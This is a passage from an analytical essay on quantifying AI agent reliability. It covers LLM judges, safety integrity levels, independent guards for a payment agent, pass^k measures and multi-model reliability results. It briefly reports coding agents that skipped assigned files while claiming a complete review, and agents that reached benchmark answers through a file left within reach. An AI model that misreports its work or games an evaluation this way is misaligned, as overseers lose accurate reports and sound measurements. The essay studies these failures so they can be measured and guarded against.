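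Classes that are too broad hide changes in the mix of tasks within them. Suppose half of the disputed invoices concern a missing delivery, with a failure probability of 0.05, and half concern the terms of a contract, with a failure probability of 0.35. The average is 0.2. If all of the disputes came to concern contract terms, the failure probability for the class would rise to 0.35, but disputed invoices would still make up 1% of the profile.

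A class that is too narrow contains too few tasks for its failure probability to be measured. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this with a statistical method that uses data from related classes to improve the estimates for classes with few observations. For example, they share information between programming in Python and in C++, but not between programming and law, which they assume draw on different skills. The estimates depend heavily on which classes are treated as related. If the estimate for disputed invoices drew on data from routine ones, which have a failure probability 400 times lower, it would be far too low.

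Tasks vary even within a narrow class. The same request may reach the agent as a scan, a spreadsheet or a badly worded email, and the agent may handle one version and fail on another. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a much older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test should therefore include the versions that suppliers send, in realistic proportions.

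### Why reliability belongs to a use

Zhao concludes from this dependence on the profile that reliability is a property of a particular group of users and how they use a system, not of the model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, for instance, tested the older model GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions, and it answered 90.9% of one and 55.2% of the other correctly. A user whose questions were 90% like the first set and 10% like the second would get about 87% correct answers, or about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

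The 5,000-year faults in Adams's study of IBM software illustrate the same point, since most customers would never have noticed a fix. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent failures. Most other collections of fault reports could not have shown this, because they don't record how much people used the software. IBM had those records because it charged customers by machine use (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*).

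Zhao uses the study to distinguish two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults to repair, so testers choose hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so the cases have to resemble that use.

Many benchmarks are closer to debug testing, so their averages can differ greatly from the failure rate an owner will see in use. If a test of the payment agent contained equal numbers of routine invoices, bank changes and disputes, the agent would fail 7% of the cases, about 21 times its failure rate at the company. The assessor can correct this by weighting each class by its real share, but only for classes that the test includes.

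So a developer can't publish one reliability figure that holds for every customer, but it could publish a failure rate for each task class. Each customer could weight those rates itself, provided its invoices resembled the developer's test cases within each class. Customers would also have to agree with the developer on what counts as a failure.

### Judging the outcome

Engineers use the term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether a run failed. It may be a person, a fixed rule, another language model or a combination of these. A rule can compare an account number with a verified record, but somebody has to judge whether a disputed invoice was due. Zhao notes that people disagree, that users report only some failures, and that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and answers they generated themselves.

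An agent is a poor judge of whether it has completed its task. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of the runs with skipped files, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

A judge who reads only the final result will also miss earlier evidence of errors. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and the agents almost always ignored it. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge who read this unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs, but they did not test this by adding such a judge. They also used a language model to annotate the runs. In the runs that had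 a human label, the model placed the error within one step of that label 59% of the time.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the failure rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relationship for success rates. For failure rates it becomes:

m = f · s + (1 − f) · a

Here m is the measured failure rate, f is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the judge catches, and a is the share of good outcomes that it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the agent's harmful payments and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Each year it flags about 30 of the 33.5 harmful payments and about 199 harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 2.3%, almost seven times the true rate.

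*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the equation for the true rate:

f = (m − a) / (s − a)

With exact values for s and a, this gives 0.00335 again. In practice, the assessor has to estimate both from cases that people have checked, and when failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of a greatly changes the result. If the assessor puts a at 1.7% instead of 2%, the corrected rate is 0.0067, twice the true value, and at 2.3% it is negative. Checking 1,000 harmless payments by hand would still leave a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points in a, which is too large for this purpose.

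The company would do better to have a person check all 230 or so flagged payments, which removes the false alarms but leaves the three or so harmful payments that the judge missed. The company can estimate the share of harmful payments the judge misses by testing it on payments known to be bad.

An estimate of a judge's accuracy may not hold for other agents or tasks. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers by two small models and calculated s − a, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell right from wrong. The judge's scores on the two models' answers were 0.40 and 0.52 for mathematics questions, and 0.09 and 0.38 for biology questions. The 0.09 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with the same estimate of the judge's accuracy, the corrected scores could indicate with high confidence that the worse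 model was better.

The payment company should therefore measure its judge's accuracy separately for each task class. It may not need an automatic judge for disputed invoices, since a person can review all 100 of them in a year. For the 9,000 routine invoices, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 180 false alarms, while only four or five payments would be harmful.

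## Deriving the required integrity level from the harm

The payment agent makes about 33.5 harmful payments a year. How good its safeguards have to be depends on how many of these the company is willing to tolerate. Safety engineers work this out in five steps:

1. List the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could cause harm.
2. Estimate how often each hazard would cause harm if nothing protected against it.
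3. Set a tolerable frequency for that harm.
4. Divide the unprotected frequency by the tolerable one to get the risk reduction factor.
5. Allocate the factor to one or more protective layers.

If a single layer has to provide the whole risk reduction, its probability of failure on demand may be at most one divided by the risk reduction factor. With a factor of 100, the layer may fail on at most one demand in 100.

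Mistakes are more likely in the list of hazards than in the arithmetic, which is easy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft has crashed because its systems failed to meet their safety requirements; the requirements were wrong or incomplete. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. If the payment company lists payments to the wrong account and payments that aren't due, but forgets that the agent could leak suppliers' bank details, its calculations won't protect it from a leak.

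### Layers of protection

Process engineers usually carry out these steps using layers of protection analysis (LOPA). British fuel depots adopted it after December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield and the vapour exploded. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) analyses a similar tank. Staff fill it 50 times a year and connect the wrong tank about once in 200 fills, so this mistake would cause 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 overfills a year.

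An overfill leads to a large explosion only if the weather is calm (probability 0.03) and the vapour ignites (0.8). Three layers also have to fail: an alarm that a control-room operator answers, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic trip. Each has a failure probability of 0.1. The frequency of explosions from this mistake is therefore:

0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year

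Chambers sets the tolerable frequency at 10⁻⁷ a year because the explosion could hurt people outside the site. For one cause alone, a further layer would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 60, which is a SIL 1 requirement. But four other causes can overfill the tank, and all five together give 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ explosions a year, which raises the factor to 219 and the requirement to SIL 2. Chambers has reviewed many company studies that considered only one cause.

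The payment company could make the same mistake. If it looked only at disputed invoices, which cause 20 harmful payments a year, and tolerated one harmful payment in ten years, it would calculate that a guard must reduce harmful payments by a factor of 200. But routine invoices and bank changes cause another 13.5 harmful payments a year, so a guard that achieved this reduction would still let one through about every six years.

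HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, gives a layer credit only if it is independent of the other layers and of the event that caused the demand. The tank's alarm uses the same gauge that staff use to decide when to stop filling. If that gauge sticks, the alarm fails too, so Chambers gives the alarm no credit for overfills with that cause. The second operator gets credit only if they have a separate way to measure the level and enough time to stop the flow.

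The same rule applies to payments. A guard that compares each account number with the supplier database can catch an agent that misreads an invoice. The company should give the guard no credit for reducing risk if the agent has already saved the wrong number in that database. The company also cannot assume that a second language model reading the same invoice is independent of the agent. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the part of the process standard on choosing a SIL, warns that its methods can understate the risk if analysts neglect common causes of failure.

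### The agent as the source of demands

In Chambers's example, the staff and the gauge create the demands, and the SIL applies to the extra layer that must stop the overfill. An agent is usually in the same position as the staff, so its errors create demands and the integrity level applies to the function that guards against those errors.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply this principle to learned components in cars and other machines. An independent monitor takes over the integrity level that the analysis first assigned to the learned component, which then counts as "non-safety related". Engineers must first find and remove shared causes of failure and any way one part's failure could spread to the other.

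That label frees the agent's developers from the techniques that a SIL prescribes, but the agent's failure rate still determines how much work the guard has to do. If the company tolerates one harmful payment in ten years, or 0.1 a year, the calculation is:

Risk reduction factor = 33.5 / 0.1 = 335

Permitted probability of a miss = 1 / 335 ≈ 0.003

The guard may therefore miss no more than about 3 in 1,000 harmful payments. It screens all 10,000 payments a year, but only the 33.5 harmful ones count as demands here, because the worst it can do to a good payment is block it. Without the guard, the agent would have to make no more than one harmful payment in 100,000, compared with about one in 300 now.

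Several layers can share the factor. If the bank independently checks the payee's name and stops four in five of the harmful payments it receives, that check contributes a factor of 5. The guard then needs a factor of only 67 and may miss about 15 in 1,000.

The company can also reduce the number of demands. If people handle the disputed invoices, 13.5 harmful payments a year remain, the factor falls to 135, and the guard can be allowed to miss about 7 in 1,000. IEC recommends that engineers first make the process itself safer and then add protection against the remaining risk.

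The required factor also rises if the agent's work gets harder. If disputed invoices grew to 5% of the total, the factor would be about 1,130.

A guard can create hazards. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) gives the example of a fire-control system that releases its smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire. A payment guard that wrongly froze a small supplier's money could leave the supplier unable to pay its staff, so false alarms belong in the list of hazards too.

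Sometimes the agent is the protective layer. If clerks prepare the payments and an agent screens them for fraud, the clerks' errors and the fraudsters' attempts are the demands, and the required integrity level applies to the agent.

### Why the payment guard is not "SIL 2"

The SIL bands for rare demands apply only to functions with at most one demand a year. This guard has 33.5, so the company can't use those bands to determine the SIL it needs, even though the guard's permitted failure probability of 0.003 lies within the SIL 2 band (10⁻³ to 10⁻²).

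The requirement that looks like SIL 2 in the other column falls short of SIL 1 in the hourly column. A tolerable frequency of 0.1 harmful payments a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, slightly above the upper limit of SIL 1.

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) shows the same effect in a system that releases gas to a flare. The safety function is allowed to fail on 5 in 1,000 demands (SIL 2) if there are two demands a year, but on only 5 in 10,000 (SIL 3) if there are 20. The permitted number of dangerous failures per hour is the same in both cases.

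Specialists disagree about which measure the process standard requires when a safety function is demanded more than once a year. Lundteigen and colleagues think the standard allows either measure but doesn't advise how to choose between them. *High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA* says the standard requires the hourly failure rate.

Even Redmill's introduction to the subject mixes up the units. In its example, equipment fails dangerously 10⁻² times an hour and the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁹ an hour. Dividing the tolerable rate by the failure rate gives a probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, but Redmill treats this as 10⁻⁷ failures an hour and arrives at SIL 2. The equipment would create about 88 demands a year, so the hourly column applies, and the protection system could fail only about 10⁻⁹ times an hour, which is SIL 4.

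Redmill also points out that the label is only shorthand, because engineers work out the required risk reduction first and then convert it into a level. The payment company can skip the conversion and require that the agent miss at most 3 in 1,000 harmful payments, when about 34 occur a year. This gives a developer more information than any SIL and avoids the error of reading a level from the wrong column of the table.

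### The automotive table

The car industry's method does not need an estimate of how often the system fails. Analysts grade each hazard on three scales, which Lohn summarises as follows:

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
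| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The standard assigns a level to each of the 36 combinations, and the level depends only on the sum of the three grades. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires no automotive integrity level.

Autonomy raises the required integrity level by removing the driver's ability to control the hazard. A hazard with severity S3 and exposure E4 requires level B if the driver can easily keep control (C1), and level D if nobody can (C3).

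An agent that orders medicines in a hospital shows how the table works. A wrong order could kill a patient (S3). Suppose the situations in which this could happen have a medium probability (E3). If a pharmacist reviews each order and can easily spot a mistake (C1), the total is 7 and the level is A. If the orders go straight to a dispensing machine (C3), the total is 9 and the level is C. C1 would probably also be unjustified if the pharmacist had only five seconds to review each order.

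Operators can also reduce exposure. Lohn suggests limiting self-driving cars to dry, sunny regions, and the hospital could similarly limit the agent to medicines that are hard to overdose on.

This method is useful before anyone has measured the agent, because exposure describes how often the dangerous situation arises, not how often the agent makes a mistake. For the same reason, a careful agent and a careless one get the same letter, so the table cannot show whether an agent is good enough. The severity scale covers only injuries, so a misdirected payment has no grade. The company could write its own scale in euros, but its letters would then have a different meaning from a carmaker's.

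### One target or one for each task class

The factor of 335 assumes that the guard misses the same share of harmful payments in every task class. The company could instead set a separate target for each class, or base the targets on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a harmful payment costs an average of €1,000 for a routine invoice, €50,000 for a change of bank details and €5,000 for a disputed invoice. The table shows the risk reduction factor the guard would need under each approach.

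| | One target for the average | Same failure rate in each class | Same expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 335 | 50 | 5 |
| Changes of bank details | 335 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Disputed invoices | 335 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful payments left per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected loss left per year | €1,655 | €545 | €1,000 |

In the middle column, each class may have at most one harmful payment in 100,000 with the guard in place. The agent fails on one change of bank details in 100, so the guard must reduce failures in that class by a factor of 1,000. In the last column, the company accepts an expected loss of €0.10 per payment.

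A target for the average is the simplest to state, but it depends on the mix of tasks. If 5% of invoices were disputed, the guard in the first column would let through about 0.34 harmful payments a year instead of 0.1. The guard in the middle column would still let through 0.1, as long as the agent's failure rate within each class stayed the same.

Separate targets also show which tasks the agent should not handle, which the average target hides. For disputed invoices, the guard would have to miss no more than one harmful payment in 20,000. Nobody is likely to build such a guard or be able to prove that it works, so people should handle the disputes.

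Weighting by money puts most of the effort into the expensive errors, but it would allow almost one misdirected routine payment a year, nine times as many as the company said it would tolerate. It also treats one loss of €5 million as equal to 5,000 losses of €1,000, although the single loss might bankrupt the company.

Targets for each class therefore seem the best default. The cost of errors should influence where the company draws the boundaries between classes and how strict it makes each target. For example, it could put payments above €500,000 in a separate class with a much lower tolerable frequency of errors.

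### Who decides what is tolerable

The limit of one harmful payment in ten years was an assumption, and no formula can produce such a limit. IEC gives methods for deriving a SIL but does not specify which SIL an application needs. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive to publish how it makes such decisions. People also seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in planes or trains, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers.

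If the payment company bears all the losses, its directors can reasonably choose the limit. They have a weaker claim to choose it if suppliers go unpaid or strangers receive the suppliers' bank details, because the suppliers bear that harm while the company gets most of the savings.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a minor risk can become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale. If 50,000 companies used the same agent and guard, one harmful payment per company every ten years would add up to 5,000 a year. No single company would see a problem, so the developer or a regulator would have to set a limit for the total.

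British law also requires a company to reduce a safety risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", even if the risk is already below a tolerable limit. Redmill notes that this conflicts with the usual timetable, because engineers fix the SIL at the start and learn only during design what further reduction would cost. They also have to reconsider the risk when better technology becomes available, which for agents could happen with every new model.

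### Money, data and rights

The standards were written mainly to protect people and the environment, but the IEC allows their methods to be used to protect assets and has guidance on functions whose failure could cause more than one type of loss. Redmill considers the term "SIL" misleading outside safety. A company can follow both positions by using the arithmetic without calling the result a SIL.

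Money is the easiest of the three to handle, because losses can be added up and sometimes recovered. For data, the company has to decide what to count. One leak of 10,000 suppliers' bank details is a single event but harms 10,000 suppliers, so a limit on the number of leaks does little to limit the harm unless it also depends on their size. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish harms a system can recover from and those it can't, and give the loss of secret information as an example of the latter. A bank that recalls a payment an hour later may well prevent the loss, but a guard that detects a leak an hour later can't be credited with preventing it, though it may limit further damage.

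Rights are the hardest case, because an average error rate may not show who is harmed. Suppose an agent that decides welfare claims wrongly refuses 0.1% of valid ones. It could be refusing 5% of valid claims from people with foreign documents, who make up 2% of claimants, and none from anyone else. The agency therefore needs a target for each group, and needs to decide whether any frequency of such refusals is acceptable without a quick and effective appeal.

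### Existing proposals for agents

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace how an error spreads through a system, for example from a corrupted record to an agent's decision and then to a customer. They give each path a score:

Risk = F · R · E · S · A / K

F is the frequency of the threat, R is how easily it can reach the system, E is how easy it is to exploit, S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the damage spreads. K is the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, so it is effectively a risk reduction factor. In simulations, K was about 1.5 for a warehouse robot and 1.3 for a banking agent. The robot's controls reduced the probability of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%. Both values of K are far below the factor of 335 that the payment guard needs.

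The method rightly gives a control no credit for a path it does not touch, and it requires analysts to model overlapping controls together instead of multiplying their effects. But the scores, about 2.6 million for the robot and 970,000 for the banking agent, come from default values and have no units. Karim and colleagues say the scores are suitable only for comparison. The method could help a company list its hazards and choose its controls, but it cannot produce a required level because it includes no tolerable frequency.

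*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead tests an agent on one task at a time and places it on a scale from R0 to R5. At R1 the agent can do the task, and at R2 it also stays within its assigned work. R3 covers confidentiality, user control and unusual situations, R4 covers resistance to attack, and R5 covers consistent and helpful behaviour.

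Testing each task separately suits agents that are good at some tasks and poor at others. The ladder would also help the payment company see, for example, that an agent that had reached only R3 should not change bank details, because it would not have shown that it could resist fraudsters. But the levels are based on general principles, not on how much harm a failure would do, so the same level could be too strict for stocktaking and too lenient for payments. McGregor and colleagues intend the ladder as a filter that leaves a few candidates for each customer to test against its own risks, and the customer would still have to derive its own target first.

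*HB-Eval* (2026) makes the most direct link to integrity levels. It measures agents on five metrics and assigns them to tiers that it presents as evidence for IEC 61508 and the automotive standard. Tier 2 requires a success rate above 80%, and Tier 3 requires 95%. These thresholds do not match the standards' bands. If every failure were dangerous, an agent with an 80% success rate would not qualify for any band, and one with 95% would reach SIL 1 only if demands were rare.

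The tiers are not derived from harm either. *HB-Eval* acknowledges that no hazard analysis connects its test scenarios to real hazards, that the mapping has not been checked against past incidents, and that a tier does not establish a SIL. Its tests also inject faults into 80% of trials, so the success rates do not describe normal use.

The statistics also have a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced, succeeded in 79.5% of trials, yet *HB-Eval* puts the probability that its underlying success rate is above 80% at 91%. Under the paper's neutral starting assumption, an observed rate below 80% must give a probability below one half. An owner should not use these tiers to set an agent's target, although the rule behind them is sound. An agent should qualify only if the evidence gives at least 95% confidence that it meets the threshold.

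## Measuring how success varies across tasks and runs

On disputed invoices, the payment agent has a 20% chance of making a harmful payment. Two different kinds of agent could have that failure rate, a patchy one and an erratic one. The patchy agent fails on every dispute that involves a contract in German, which is one dispute in five, and never fails on any other. The erratic agent can fail on any dispute, with a probability of 0.2 each time.

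The company can make the patchy agent safe by sending German contracts to a person, who would review 20 disputes a year and prevent all 20 harmful payments. No such rule exists for the erratic agent, and reviewing 20 disputes chosen at random would prevent only about four. Engineers can also reproduce the patchy agent's failures on demand, which makes the cause easier to find. For these reasons, Rabanser and colleagues consider the patchy kind of agent far more manageable.

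The patchy agent's failure rate rises with the share of German contracts, while the erratic agent's stays at 20%. Unless the company can recognise the failing tasks in advance, the patchy agent's failures will look as random as the erratic agent's.

Testing each dispute once cannot distinguish the two agents, because both will fail on about 20 in 100. An assessor has to run each dispute several times.

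### Success on one particular task

The per-task success probability is the chance that an agent succeeds on any one run of a particular task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) write it as ρ in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. It depends on the task, the agent, the agent's tools and the rule that decides what counts as success. For example, a dispute with ρ = 0.99 for one agent may have ρ = 0.3 for another. The obvious estimate of ρ is the number of successes divided by the number of runs.

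The average of ρ over all tasks is the ordinary success rate, μ. The variation in outcomes around that average has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = variance of ρ between tasks + average of ρ(1 − ρ)

The last term is the variation between runs of the same task. Both agents have μ = 0.8, so the total variation is 0.16 for each. All of it is between tasks for the patchy agent, since ρ is always 0 or 1, and between runs for the erratic agent. Most real agents have both kinds of variation.

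A few runs per task can make an erratic agent look patchy. The erratic agent has a 20% chance of failing each run, whatever the dispute. If it attempts 100 disputes five times each, it will typically succeed on all five runs for about 33 disputes, on four runs for 41, on three for 20 and on two or fewer for 6. An assessor might wrongly conclude that the agent never fails on those 33 disputes.

Repeated runs are also no substitute for more tasks. In a simulated example, Milletarì and Kundu ran 20 tasks 20 times each and estimated the average success rate for the wider population of tasks. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, when it should have been 0.073.

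### Succeeding every time and succeeding at least once

Two common measures summarise repeated runs. The first, pass^k, is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The second, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For a single task with independent runs:

pass^k = ρᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

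A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. The two agents compare as follows:

| | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a single run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5: all five runs succeed | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5: at least one run succeeds | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

Despite their similar names, pass@k rises with k while pass^k falls. A high pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer has tests that show which version of the code works. It does not help the payment company, since one success in five attempts may come with four harmful payments. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance differences between attempts.

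Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, but it is easily misread as the chance of handling k different tasks. The patchy agent's pass^5 of 0.80 applies to five attempts at the same dispute. For five disputes drawn at random, both agents have a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of handling them all. The measure therefore matters most when nearly identical tasks recur, such as a monthly invoice from the same supplier.

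The assessor has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k instead would give the patchy agent 0.33 rather than 0.80. The difference between the two results is zero only if every task has the same success probability ρ. For k = 2, it equals the variance of ρ between tasks.

With a limited number of runs, the estimate needs some care. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is:

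[c · (c − 1) · … · (c − k + 1)] / [n · (n − 1) · … · (n − k + 1)]

This is the share of all selections of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, it is (4 · 3 · 2) / (5 · 4 · 3) = 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate of 4/5 instead gives 0.51. That method is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. For a task with a true success probability of 0.5, the true pass^3 is 0.125, but cubing the observed success rate gives an average of 0.2 over many sets of five runs.

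*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks called Thinkingbox, runs each task 20 times. It still uses the shortcut, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. But those zeros cancel out overestimates on other tasks. The shortcut's error can be large. If each task has a success probability of 0.9, the true pass^20 is 0.12, while the shortcut averages about 0.26. An assessor trying to show that an agent is safe should not choose an estimate that overstates its reliability.

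Per-task results can also reveal changes that the average hides. Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox to compare a Qwen model before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. The average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate rose on only 69 of them, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Some of the falls were probably chance, but a bank that looked only at the average would not know to check them. Over the whole benchmark, pass@20 hardly changed, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do occasionally.

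Consistency can also depend on the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right either all three times or never. The payment company should therefore calculate pass^k separately for routine invoices, bank changes and disputes.

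### How often repeated runs agree

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research non-profit METR, reports a pattern between the patchy agent and the erratic one. METR gives agents software tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

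All six GPT-5 runs had the same outcome on two thirds of tasks. If every task had been a coin toss, that would have happened on only about 3% of them. But the third of tasks that succeeded in all six runs may include some on which GPT-5 would fail one time in ten, since a task with a success probability of 0.9 produces six successes in a row 53% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For 83% of the pairs of task and model, the repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) cites their figure in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

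Nguyen and Fithian compared the 83% agreement between runs with a prediction of about 60%. They calculated the prediction from a curve that gives each model's chance of success according to how long a task takes a human, assuming that the curve was right and that all runs were independent.

The excess agreement can arise even if runs don't influence each other. The curve gives two tasks the same success probability if people take equally long over them. If a model nearly always succeeds at one and almost never at the other, runs of each task will agree more often than the curve predicts. So human time is only a rough guide to which tasks an agent will fail.

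Nguyen and Fithian found that giving each task its own difficulty and each model its own ability was not enough. They also had to allow for further agreement between a model's runs on the same task, because those two numbers do not fully describe how well a particular model suits a particular task. An owner's list of one model's failures may therefore be a poor guide to the failures of its replacement.

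The formulas for pass^k and pass@k assume that runs are independent once the task is fixed, which can fail in practice. If a payment database is down for an hour and the tester runs the same invoice five times during that hour, all five runs will fail, although the agent might have succeeded on another day. Spreading the runs over several days reduces this problem.

### Four dimensions of reliability

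Rabanser and colleagues go beyond success and failure. From practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, they derive four dimensions of reliability and twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The main ones are:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | For outcomes: average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
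| Robustness | How far accuracy drops with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Accuracy under the disturbance / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

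p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact on the web and using it in a calculation. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it; this setting controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. An agent that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent than their results suggest.

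They then tested the agents under altered conditions. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations. Tool calls had a 0.2 probability of hitting a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In another test, field names and date formats changed while the information stayed the same. After finishing a task, each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules, such as wrong refunds or a failure to check a customer's identity.

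### Results for 15 models

The team keeps its latest results in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The figures below are averages across the two benchmarks. Each row gives the lowest and highest scores among all 15 models, and the score for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 71.1% |
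| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
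| Share of tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% | 96% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' accuracy improved greatly over two years, but their reliability improved only slightly. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but rewording a request could reduce some agents' accuracy by a fifth or more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

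Consistency also depended heavily on the type of work. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for overall consistency on the airline tasks and only 0.61 on GAIA. On the airline tasks, the most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, which is relevant to any company that wants an agent to make payments.

Two corrections affect how these results compare with older ones. Agents could previously find some of GAIA's answers in a file left within their reach or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and the team has blocked both. It has also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a task a score of one if all five runs agreed and zero otherwise. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's newsletter article, reported scores of 30% to 75% under the old formula. Those figures are the share of tasks with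 unanimous runs, so they are not comparable with the current scores.

### Full marks for failing every time

An agent that fails a task on all five runs has a success rate of p = 0, so its outcome consistency is (2 · 0 − 1)² = 1, a perfect score. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent was right only 12.9% of the time but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as three agents with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%.

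The overall score has the same feature. One agent with an accuracy of 25.7% on GAIA had an overall reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 62.8%, had 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures this way to separate reliability from capability. That is reasonable, and an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage, but people should use the reliability score only alongside accuracy.

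The formula also scores erratic agents slightly too high when there are few runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0. With five runs per task, it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can never split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five have the same result.

### Why safety stays out of the total

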